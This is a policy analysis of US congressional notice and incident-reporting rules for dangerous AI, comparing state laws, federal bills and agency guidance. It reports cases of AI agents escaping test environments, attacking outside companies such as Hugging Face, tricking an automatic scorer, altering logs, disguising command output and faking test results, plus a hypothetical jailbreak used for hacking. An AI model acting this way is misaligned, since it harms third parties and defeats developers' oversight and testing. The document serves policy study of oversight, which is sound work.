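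One advantage of putting duties on agencies is that Congress can withhold funding from an agency that fails to report, which it could not do to an AI developer. The House committee voted for an amendment to withhold some of the funding of the director of national intelligence's office until it delivered overdue reports on elections, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. The overdue reports also show that agencies miss deadlines that are already law.

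The Senate committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May, and the House committee passed its version on 20 July. Congress often folds the intelligence bill into the annual defence bill, as it did in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a 2027 defence bill by mid-October. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single text, including which AI provisions to keep.

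### An agency that wants to exploit a capability quietly

Imagine that the NSA tests an AI model that anyone can buy, and finds a series of prompts that gets around its safeguards. The model then finds unknown flaws in a popular router and writes code to exploit them. A foreign military and American hospitals both use these routers. The NSA wants to read the foreign military's communications without telling anyone, including the developer.

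The router flaws would go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, unless an exemption applied. The board might let the NSA keep them secret, and the intelligence committees would see them only as part of a total in the next annual report.

The prompts are harder to classify. The 2017 rules may not cover them, while the Senate bill's definition of an AI vulnerability clearly would. But the bill lets the NSA decide whether such weaknesses need review, even though in this case the NSA would be the agency that wanted to exploit one.

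Congress would be most likely to hear about the spying operation. It should count as a significant anticipated activity because it is a new collection technique, although the NSA would make that judgement itself and might brief only the Gang of Four. Sabotaging the routers to influence events abroad would probably require a covert action finding, and a military cyber operation could require notice within 48 hours. The plan might also appear in the next section 705 report on novel uses. Deeks's statute would require the president's signature if exposing the tool could seriously damage relations with the other country, which seems likely.

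None of these rules clearly covers the fact that a product on sale can break into hospital networks. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would not apply, because the model's ability to hack is not a flaw in the model. A notice about the operation would probably focus on the foreign target. But to protect the public, Congress would most need to know that the model can break into hospital networks, because any customer who found the same prompts could attack the hospitals.

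The NSA would have a serious argument against telling the developer or the public. If the developer found out, it would block the prompts, and the NSA might lose a valuable source of intelligence. That argument doesn't apply to the intelligence committees, which already hold secrets of this kind.

The NSA could also lose the cooperation of AI companies by keeping quiet. If it had found the prompts in the section 704 test-bed, the developer would have agreed to the test partly to learn about such weaknesses. The bill requires the NSA to share only "relevant" guidance, so the agency could withhold some of what it found. A developer that discovered the NSA had done this would have little reason to submit its next model.

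Congress could deal with the example by requiring an agency to tell the intelligence committees when it finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model outside the government's control, whether or not it plans to use the capability. The agency would also say whether it had told the developer. The rule should cover Commerce's testing centre as well as the NSA. For decades, presidents have objected to intelligence notice laws on the grounds that the executive branch controls classified information, but they have mostly complied. A president could make the same objection to this rule.

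## The case against confidential notice: use existing powers, or tell the public

Some critics of confidential notice think a new duty to notify Congress is unnecessary, because Congress can already question AI companies, and agencies can already punish them. Others think a confidential warning would reach too few people and miss most of those able to understand it.

### Existing law and the December hearing

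At *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), a hearing held by two House Oversight Committee subcommittees on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, argued for relying on existing law. He said the country already had laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers, and he wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones" (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). He also doubted that regulation could keep up, because if a rule took two or three years to develop, the technology would probably look entirely different by the time it took effect (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

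Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, said that the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents traced back to human decisions: "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives". He argued that the law can therefore require those people to take reasonable care. Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices and lets the agency investigate developers' data security. If that gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes, he was open to a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks.

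The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. This supports Chilson's view that an agency can demand records without a new statute, although both companies had themselves announced the incidents.

Computer crime law is less useful here. As Johnson explains, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes someone criminally liable only if they specifically intended to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the AI incidents no human asked for a break-in. This gap is at least one answer to Burlison's question about where existing law falls short. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the act to make developers liable.

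A duty of notice is meant to inform Congress of dangers, including those that have not hurt anyone yet. Even a perfect computer crime law would not do this, because it would only establish who can be punished once a break-in is discovered.

Burlison's point about speed is stronger. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022. More than four years later, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology was still urging the government to implement it, and warned that until then incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way". Regulations for a duty to report dangerous AI could take just as long. But the duty would probably stay useful longer than a technical standard. A rule about how to build a test environment may be obsolete in two years, when it would still make sense to require a company to report that its model had broken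 into someone else's computers.

### Hearings, briefings and voluntary disclosure

Congress has held several hearings on the subject. A Senate subcommittee questioned researchers and legal experts about rogue AI on 30 September, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. A House subcommittee will discuss AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident on 10 December, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*. The witnesses have mainly been outside experts, who can explain how an AI agent escapes its test environment but don't have the companies' records.

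Members can also arrange briefings. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers and help them respond quickly to incidents. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the caucus also wants to help members who do not sit on the relevant committees. That is an advantage over a notice that only ten office-holders may read. But a caucus is informal and cannot compel anyone to attend, and its three co-chairs, Nathaniel Moran, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are also working on legislation.

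Companies' promises to tell the government vary. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared them in late 2025. Anthropic had promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Neither Anthropic's promise nor Google DeepMind's mentions Congress.

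Some companies nevertheless publish a great deal. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revealed an internal model that the company had no plans to release. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to. He added that this was good news only if Anthropic was not leaving out the worst of it. Members of Congress have no way to check whether it was.

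### Casar's questions to Anthropic

Members of Congress can seek information about AI incidents by writing to the company involved. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other House members sent the company 17 numbered questions, many with several parts, and asked it to publish its logs of the incidents and reply within two weeks. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the letter. A similar letter to OpenAI had 29 signatories, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

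The members asked good questions about whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand, what its prompts had told the models, and what rules governed when staff had to report an incident to the company's leaders or the government. They also challenged Anthropic's explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic had based that explanation on the models' written reasoning, and the members pointed out that the company's own research had found such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour.

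Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and said it did not fully answer most of the questions. Anthropic's July announcement, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), already contained most of what he quoted or summarised from the response, including the number of test runs the company had searched, when it had begun looking, and one model's reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. The main new detail was that Anthropic had run follow-up experiments, but by Casar's account the response gave very little information about the results.

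The company published more over the following weeks.

| What the members asked | Anthropic's reply of 24 August, according to Casar | What Anthropic had published by September |
|---|---|---|
| Will it release the logs? | It did not release them | The transcript of one incident |
| How did a model try to get money, and how close did it come? | Not fully answered | The model tried credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed |
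| What evidence, apart from the model's own words, shows that it believed it was in a simulation? | Experiments described, with little about the results | Results of several experiments, which led Anthropic to withdraw its earlier claim |
| Has it found every such incident? | Not fully answered | A fourth incident, from January 2026, and a wider search that found no others as severe |
| How often in the past year did internal models act outside their limits, and whom did the company tell? | Not addressed | Models had used various flaws in test environments, without compromising outside systems; no total |

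Anthropic had reasons for holding back. In July it said it could not release more transcripts yet because it had to protect the organisations its models had attacked, one of which it had not managed to reach. Its investigation was also unfinished. A week after replying to Casar, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which it acknowledged two problems with the models' behaviour as well as the security failure, but said it was still working out how much the models had understood. Some of the members' questions were also demands that Anthropic commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" no repeat, which no careful company could do.

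Waiting did produce better answers. Anthropic wrote in its September account that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. A company that must answer within two weeks may give Congress its first theory, which in this case was wrong.

None of this explains why Anthropic did not tell Casar how many times its internal models had exceeded their limits, or describe its rules for reporting incidents to the government. A total would not identify a victim, and reporting rules do not depend on the outcome of an investigation. Those answers would also have been the most useful for deciding whether the country needs a reporting law.

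Casar had asked Anthropic to publish the logs, and Anthropic refused partly to protect the victims. That objection would have been much weaker if he could have received the logs in confidence, so the exchange also offers some support for confidential notice, which both groups of critics reject.

### What a subpoena would add

Casar set a new deadline of 15 September, but he had no way to enforce it. Each chamber of Congress has the power to compel information, and the House delegates that power to committees, not to individual members. A committee can vote to issue a subpoena or allow its chair to issue one. Casar sits on the Oversight Committee, but as a member of the minority he could not issue a subpoena alone, and 21 more signatures gave him no more legal power. A false answer to his letter would probably not have been a crime under the main federal law against false statements, because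 in congressional inquiries that law generally applies only to investigations authorised by a committee or other official body.

He had the same trouble with hearings. The day he sent his letters to the companies, he also urged the Speaker to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). House Democrats needed the Speaker's help to put the executives under oath, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

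Minority members sometimes get a subpoena by winning over members of the majority. In July 2025, three Republicans on an Oversight subcommittee joined Democrats to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Summer Lee, who proposed that subpoena, later signed Casar's letter to Anthropic.

A subpoena would have legally required Anthropic to answer the members' questions. If Anthropic had refused, the House could have voted to hold it in contempt and referred the case for prosecution, or asked a court to order the company to hand over the records. A committee could also have agreed to keep the logs confidential.

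But subpoenas can be slow to enforce. When the classified advertising site Backpage resisted a Senate subpoena issued in October 2015, a court did not order its chief executive to comply until August 2016. A House subpoena also lapses when the Congress that issued it ends. Democrats on the Oversight Committee have promised investigations of AI companies starting in January, so a committee they run could subpoena Anthropic for answers to the same questions.

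A subpoena, like any request, works only if the committee knows enough to ask, and Casar wrote only after Anthropic had announced the break-ins. But his question about everything internal models had done in the past year would also bring out unannounced incidents. If a committee compelled every developer to answer that question each year, the result would be close to a notification duty, though the next chair could drop it.

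### Why the public might be a better recipient

Supporters of public disclosure can point to how Anthropic discovered its incidents. It began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By the next day it had identified three break-ins. It then contacted the affected organisations, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential notice to ten congressional leaders, Anthropic might not have known to look.

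Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, writing for LawAI, emphasise the value of outside expertise. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they observe that within days of the Hugging Face disclosures, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were publicly analysing the break-in. These commentators asked how hard the test environment had been to escape, whether the prompts had pushed the models towards cheating, and how much the models differed from those on sale. The answers determine how alarming the incident was, but a congressional leader reading a short secret notice might not think to ask these questions.

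Outside readers can also notice what others overlook. Most coverage of Anthropic's August Risk Report focused on its new estimate of misalignment risk, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a passage about filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run those filters on its contractors' conversations.

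Legislators can also act on a warning more easily when they can discuss it openly. Public accounts of the summer's incidents led within weeks to a bill and two sets of letters, and later helped prompt the new caucus.

Arnold and Llerena want clear rules to protect companies' secrets, and they want agencies to share what they learn with legislatures. They do not oppose confidential reports or want everything published, but they worry that a report will go unused at an agency that lacks the authority or expertise to act on it. Confidential notice to a few legislators could fail in the same way.

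### What outside investigators found

The fullest test of outside scrutiny came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research published their own. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They write that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

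They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, exchanging some 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators also corrected the usual explanation of the motive. The agents had worked out how to generate the test answers within four hours, according to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026). Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked and then trick it into accepting those answers. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. In more than 7% of the transcripts,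 an agent had disguised a command's output, although the examples the investigators saw were easily spotted tests. The investigators rarely found agents that seemed to want to deceive humans. Anyone writing a law about "deceptive" AI would need this kind of detail.

OpenAI's own report was less technical than the account Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier. It described warning signs that the company had missed, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. But it contained no code and omitted the exact prompt that researchers had given the agents, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Without the prompt, outsiders cannot fully answer one of Arnold and Llerena's main questions, whether the instructions had encouraged the agents to cheat.

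OpenAI kept the outside investigation narrow. The investigators looked almost entirely at one week in July, and their agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and its plans to prevent another. Rep. Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope", according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). A committee with subpoena power could have asked about everything the investigation left out.

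These findings support independent investigation more clearly than they support publication. The investigators learned so much because they could read roughly 1,300 transcripts and talk to OpenAI's staff, which the public could not do. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident in a similar way when, while preparing files for METR, it came across records its first search had missed. It has since agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, with access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Congress could hire or appoint investigators with the same access and have them report in private.

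Publication still helps, because it lets other experts check the investigators' conclusions. Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying incident for this reason. In that incident, the company's model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

### Details that would help attackers

The strongest argument against publication is that an honest account of a dangerous model can also help criminals, for example by describing a way around its safeguards. Arnold and Llerena accept that this worry is real.

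It is a reason to withhold or delay particular details, not to hide the incident itself. In July, Anthropic described what had happened without naming the organisations its models had attacked. A law could likewise require other developers to publish a prompt account of any serious incident and give the sensitive technical details to Congress and the responsible agency in confidence. Members could then question the company in public about the published account and in private about the confidential details.

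The division is harder to make for a dangerous capability that has not led to an incident. An announcement that an unreleased model can help a novice make a nerve agent would give outside experts little to analyse unless it included the test results, which might be hazardous. Thieves would also learn which model was worth stealing. Confidential notice makes the most sense in such cases.

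## What should trigger a notice

Confidential notice is most useful for a dangerous capability that has not yet led to an incident, but that is also the hardest thing to describe in a law. The covert action statute has a simple trigger, since the duty to tell Congress begins when the president signs a finding. When a model gradually becomes able to help with a biological weapon, no similar formal act marks the change, and experts may disagree about whether it has happened.

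Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by writing laws about incidents. Even then, a company's duty to report can depend on two or three undefined words.

### The "critical safety incident"

Three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define in the same way. They are the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The definition has four parts:

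- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it does not count.

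A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

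If thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in existence, these laws would not require the developer to report it until someone died or was injured. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has a wider definition that also counts thefts causing property damage, but that definition only helps decide which employees the law protects.

New York's legislature first chose a much broader trigger. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the original bill covered theft or escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use, critical failures of a developer's controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". An event did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy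 Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026 that aligned key definitions with California's.

The federal FRONTIER Act keeps the four parts but no longer requires death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk also adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available". The second change fits the danger from novices better, since a novice may need only fairly basic help. However, the bill does not define "loss of control".

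### Seven categories in the AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has a much longer list and is the only one of these measures that makes a capability reportable in its own right.

| Category | What a developer would report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive testers or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | Excludes some behaviour in tests |
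| B | Theft of weights, or a model's own attempt to move them out | An attempted theft must have had a credible prospect of success |
| C | Capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure | The attacks could pose serious risks to national security or public safety |
| D | Evidence that a model can automate AI research or greatly speed it up | The model showed this "when unprompted", and the developer has reason to expect serious implications |
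| E | Capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | The model helps people who would otherwise lack the ability, and the risk could be serious |
| F | Near misses of the kinds in A to E | The risk was serious, and only luck or other outside circumstances prevented the harm |
| G | Anything else the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation | It relates to serious harm to national security or public safety |

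The duty to notify begins when a developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred". This wording fits capabilities badly, because a capability does not occur on a particular day. The sensible reading is that the duty begins when a test reveals the capability, and Moran could amend the bill to state this.

The phrase "when unprompted" in category D is a bigger problem. Developers use models for AI research by giving them research tasks, so a company could argue that its model had never automated anything without a prompt. If Moran means research that goes beyond what the model was told to do, the category would miss the ordinary case of a company deliberately handing its research over to a model, which Congress would probably want to know about too.

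Category F treats a near miss as reportable only if the developer's safeguards did not prevent the harm. For example, a near miss is reportable if a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent to a user who is merely curious and does nothing with them, but not if the developer's filter blocks the answer. This rule keeps the number of reports down, but it also leaves out evidence about which safeguards work. Hoefer considers that evidence one of the main benefits of collecting reports.

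### The federal definition of a control incident

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October instead define a "control incident" by an agent's significant uninstructed actions, whether or not those actions cause harm or involve deception. The agencies identify a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information, so one event can be both. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent moves physical equipment, contacts outsiders or makes a payment without permission.

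The agencies' definition of a near miss is broader than Moran's because it applies regardless of what prevented the incident. An agent that nearly escaped its test environment would count even if the company's monitoring stopped it. The definition's weak point is that the agencies do not define "significant".

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, according to Arnold and Llerena, who applied the state definition to it in July. Only California's law was in force at the time, since New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. Three of the definition's four parts did not apply because the break-in caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth part, deception, applies only if the event meets all of its conditions.

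The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and stolen information to pass its test, which could count as using deceptive techniques. But they could have been using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

Later evidence strengthened the case that deception had occurred but did not settle it. The outside investigators found agents that tried to alter records or trick the automatic scorer, but few whose behavior seemed aimed at deceiving humans. A court would have to decide whether fooling a company's software counts as deceiving the company, and whether a scorer is part of the company's "controls or monitoring".

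The exemption for evaluations "designed to elicit" the behaviour probably does not apply. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well the models could hack in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the company had not contemplated an attack on a real business.

They thought the hardest condition to meet was that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hacking ability raises the harm a model could do, but so do most improvements in AI, and this break-in was far from causing mass casualties. However, the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in involved both, and lacked only the scale. Still, a company that did not want to report it would have a reasonable argument for not doing so.

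OpenAI would also have had to work all this out in July, before the investigators had read the transcripts. Arnold and Llerena object that a company should not need this information before it reports, because reports are supposed to produce it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, whether an incident triggers a notice would depend mainly on the meaning of "loss of control". In the ordinary sense, OpenAI lost control of agents that left their test environment and attacked another company. But its lawyers could argue that a developer loses control only when it can no longer shut a model down. The ordinary sense suits a reporting law better, because the government should hear about a problem before a developer needs help stopping its model. Obernolte and Trahan could settle this by defining the term to include any time an agent operates outside its authorised environment without permission.

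The AI Incident Reporting Act applies more clearly, provided that the Commerce Department had designated the model, because the agents obtained unauthorised access to systems, which category A covers. OpenAI might invoke the exemption for behaviour elicited "solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Whether the exemption fits depends on how broadly the behaviour is described, since the test was designed to elicit breaking into computers but not attacking a real company. The exemption also requires that the behaviour not be indicative of what the model would do in deployment, which OpenAI would have had trouble showing so soon after the event.

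Category C would probably have applied even earlier. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and the category describes this kind of capability. If earlier tests had shown that the model could find and exploit such flaws, the developer's duty would have begun before the break-in.

The break-in most easily fits the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA. The agents compromised controls meant to keep them off the internet, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The unpublished prompt may have encouraged aggressive behaviour, but telling agents to solve a hacking problem does not amount to telling them to attack an uninvolved company.

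A broad definition could also have produced a warning before the attack. In late May, more than a month earlier, an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet. The agent had hurt no one, so the state laws would not have required a report unless the episode met all the conditions for deception. Under the federal guidance, the episode was at least a near miss and arguably a control incident. A report would have required someone at OpenAI to write down what had happened and why, though it might not have prevented the break-in.

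### A dangerous test result with no incident

Suppose an internal test suggests a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The weights are secure, the model has done only what the testers asked, and nobody outside the company has used it.

This is not a critical safety incident under the California, New York or Illinois law, or under the FRONTIER Act. It is not a control incident either, because the testers instructed the model.

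The result might still reach an agency through the regular summaries of internal risk that all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act require from large developers. But if only the company's own scientists use the model, internal use may pose little risk, and the main danger comes from the model's release or theft. The developer could then honestly report that internal use was safe and omit its most alarming finding.

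Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, so legislators could read about the result then. A developer that never released the model would not have to publish anything. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer that, for security reasons, shared a model under confidentiality obligations send the summary to the Under Secretary of Commerce and delay publication. A limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview might qualify for the delay.

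Only category E of the AI Incident Reporting Act clearly covers the pathogen result, and the developer must still decide when its belief becomes reasonable. If ten novices using the model plan the work better than ten without it, but two of the company's biologists doubt that any of them could succeed in a laboratory, the company could report at once or run a larger trial first. The category covers capabilities that "could" materially help, which favours reporting at once. It concerns what the model can do and has no exception for safeguards, though a company might argue that its own would block the answers.

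| Definition | Hugging Face break-in | Pathogen test result |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Doubtful: depends on deception and catastrophic risk | Not an incident |
| New York's original bill | Probably reportable | Probably not an incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably reportable, depending on "loss of control" | Not an incident |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reportable if Commerce had designated the model | Reportable once the developer reasonably believes the model has the capability |
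| Federal guidance (voluntary) | Control incident | Neither a control incident nor a near miss |

### Missing warnings or burying them

Arnold and Llerena point out that if the trigger is so narrow that developers have to report only events that kill people or cause enormous damage, the government will learn little that it and the public do not already know. Legislators would learn of such events from the news before the notice arrived.

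A trigger can also be too broad. Arnold and Llerena describe a test by METR in which a model, told to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead of doing the work. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Category A of the AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts to deceive evaluators and, unlike categories C to F, does not require a serious risk. The exemption for tests would not cover this case, because METR had not designed the task to elicit cheating. Read literally, the bill would require a developer to report a faked screenshot from its own tests to the Secretary of Commerce.

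Companies would also have good reason to report when in doubt, because the bill would fine them for reporting late but not for reporting unnecessarily. The number of reports would grow further as models improved. Mythos Preview clearly had the hacking skills that category C describes, and every leading model released since then probably has them too. The first notice that a model can find serious flaws in every major operating system would be important news to Congress, but Congress would learn very little from the tenth.

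Whether too many notices are worse than too few depends on who receives them. An agency with technical staff can sort through a hundred reports and look for patterns, so too many is better. Ten congressional leaders with other jobs cannot do this, and if half of their notices are about AI models cheating on tests, they may well miss the one about a pathogen.

### Separating urgent notices from the rest

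One solution is a broad trigger for reports to the agency and a narrower one for urgent notices to legislators. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar split for developers, with wide categories for short, simple reports and narrower ones for more burdensome disclosures. They would make stolen weights and loss of control reportable even if no harm followed, but incidents involving neither could also be reportable.

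Someone then has to decide how serious each event is. Until officials agree on a common scale, the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA leaves companies to set up their own severity scores. Companies have an incentive to score incidents low, and so does a Secretary of Commerce who wants to avoid trouble with Congress.

Congress could reduce this problem by basing urgent notices on facts that require little judgement. For example, a notice could be due whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company, or whenever anyone, including the model itself, moves a frontier model's weights outside the company without permission. The Hugging Face break-in would require a notice, but a faked screenshot would not. Lawyers could still argue about borderline events, such as whether Anthropic's model gained unauthorised access when it filed visa applications through a public website.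 Congress could accept a few unnecessary notices about such events.

### Letting an agency revise the list

Any fixed list of triggers will soon be out of date. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to revise what developers report, because an event that is surprising now may become familiar and well understood. Officials are also still developing the basic vocabulary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 participants. After the meeting, the agency listed updates to its incident response guidelines among its future work.

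New York's regulators can write rules, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). SB 53 requires those recommendations to cover the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which needs revising more than the other two.

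The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it. Yet it would also require the under secretary to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing.

An agency that controls the trigger could also narrow the duty, perhaps under pressure from companies or the White House. The AI Incident Reporting Act partly guards against this, because Category G lets the Secretary add new matters but not remove the six other categories. The Secretary could still weaken the duty by designating few models, so Congress should also define a minimum set of models that the law must cover.

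### Regular reports on capabilities

Regular reports suit capabilities better than incidents, because a capability has no clear date. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models. They cite the argument of METR and similar organisations that a regular schedule saves time and removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. A legislator who reads four reports a year on the same models can also see how quickly the models' abilities are growing, which is hard to tell from a single notice.

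This would work only if legislators received these reports. Illinois and California let officials pass incident reports to the legislature, but neither state's law has a similar provision for the summaries of internal risk. New York's office may share both with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions on sharing the internal assessments confusing, because those assessments may be the most likely source of information about national security. The summaries should also cover all of a model's dangerous capabilities, not only the risks from using it internally. Otherwise they could still omit the pathogen result.

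Even complete quarterly reports may come too late. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, so Congress could have read about the model in the news before the next report was due. A sudden jump in a dangerous capability therefore needs its own notice.

### Using developers' own thresholds

Developers have already defined some thresholds that could trigger a notice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain how they test whether a model has crossed them. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act have similar requirements, and Illinois will add one in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could require notice when a developer concludes that a model has crossed one of these thresholds.

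This would create something close to a signed finding for a capability. The company would have made a decision on a known date, usually in writing, so it could hardly claim later that it had not understood the danger. It would also send a notice only when a capability first crossed the threshold, rather than after every small improvement.

The weakness is that the companies write the thresholds. A company can set its thresholds high or change them later, though it must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Two companies with equally dangerous models might therefore have different duties. Even a threshold set in good faith can miss something important. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview, so a notice tied to that policy might never have reached Congress.

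The FRONTIER Act offers the start of a solution, because the under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. These could include common thresholds for biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research, which companies could make stricter but not weaker. The hacking threshold could be a result on an agreed set of tests, and the biology threshold could be based on how much a model improves novices' performance in a trial. Officials would have to update the tests often, and choosing the thresholds would still take judgement, but every developer would face the same minimum.

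A company could still delay a notice by never formally concluding that its model had crossed the threshold. The RAISE Act addresses this problem for incidents by starting the reporting period when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the same rule applied to capabilities, the company in the pathogen example could run its larger trial, but it could not wait for the result before sending a notice if the first trial had already given it good reason to believe the danger was real.

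## How quickly legislators should be told

A seven-day deadline starts only when the developer knows about the danger, so Congress may hear about it more than a week after the event. Someone must first detect the event and then work out what it means. Once the developer has reported it, an agency may take weeks to tell Congress. A legal deadline shortens only the wait for the developer's report and the wait for the agency to tell Congress. Hoefer makes a related point about the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, where he counts at least three different clocks.

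### Events that nobody noticed

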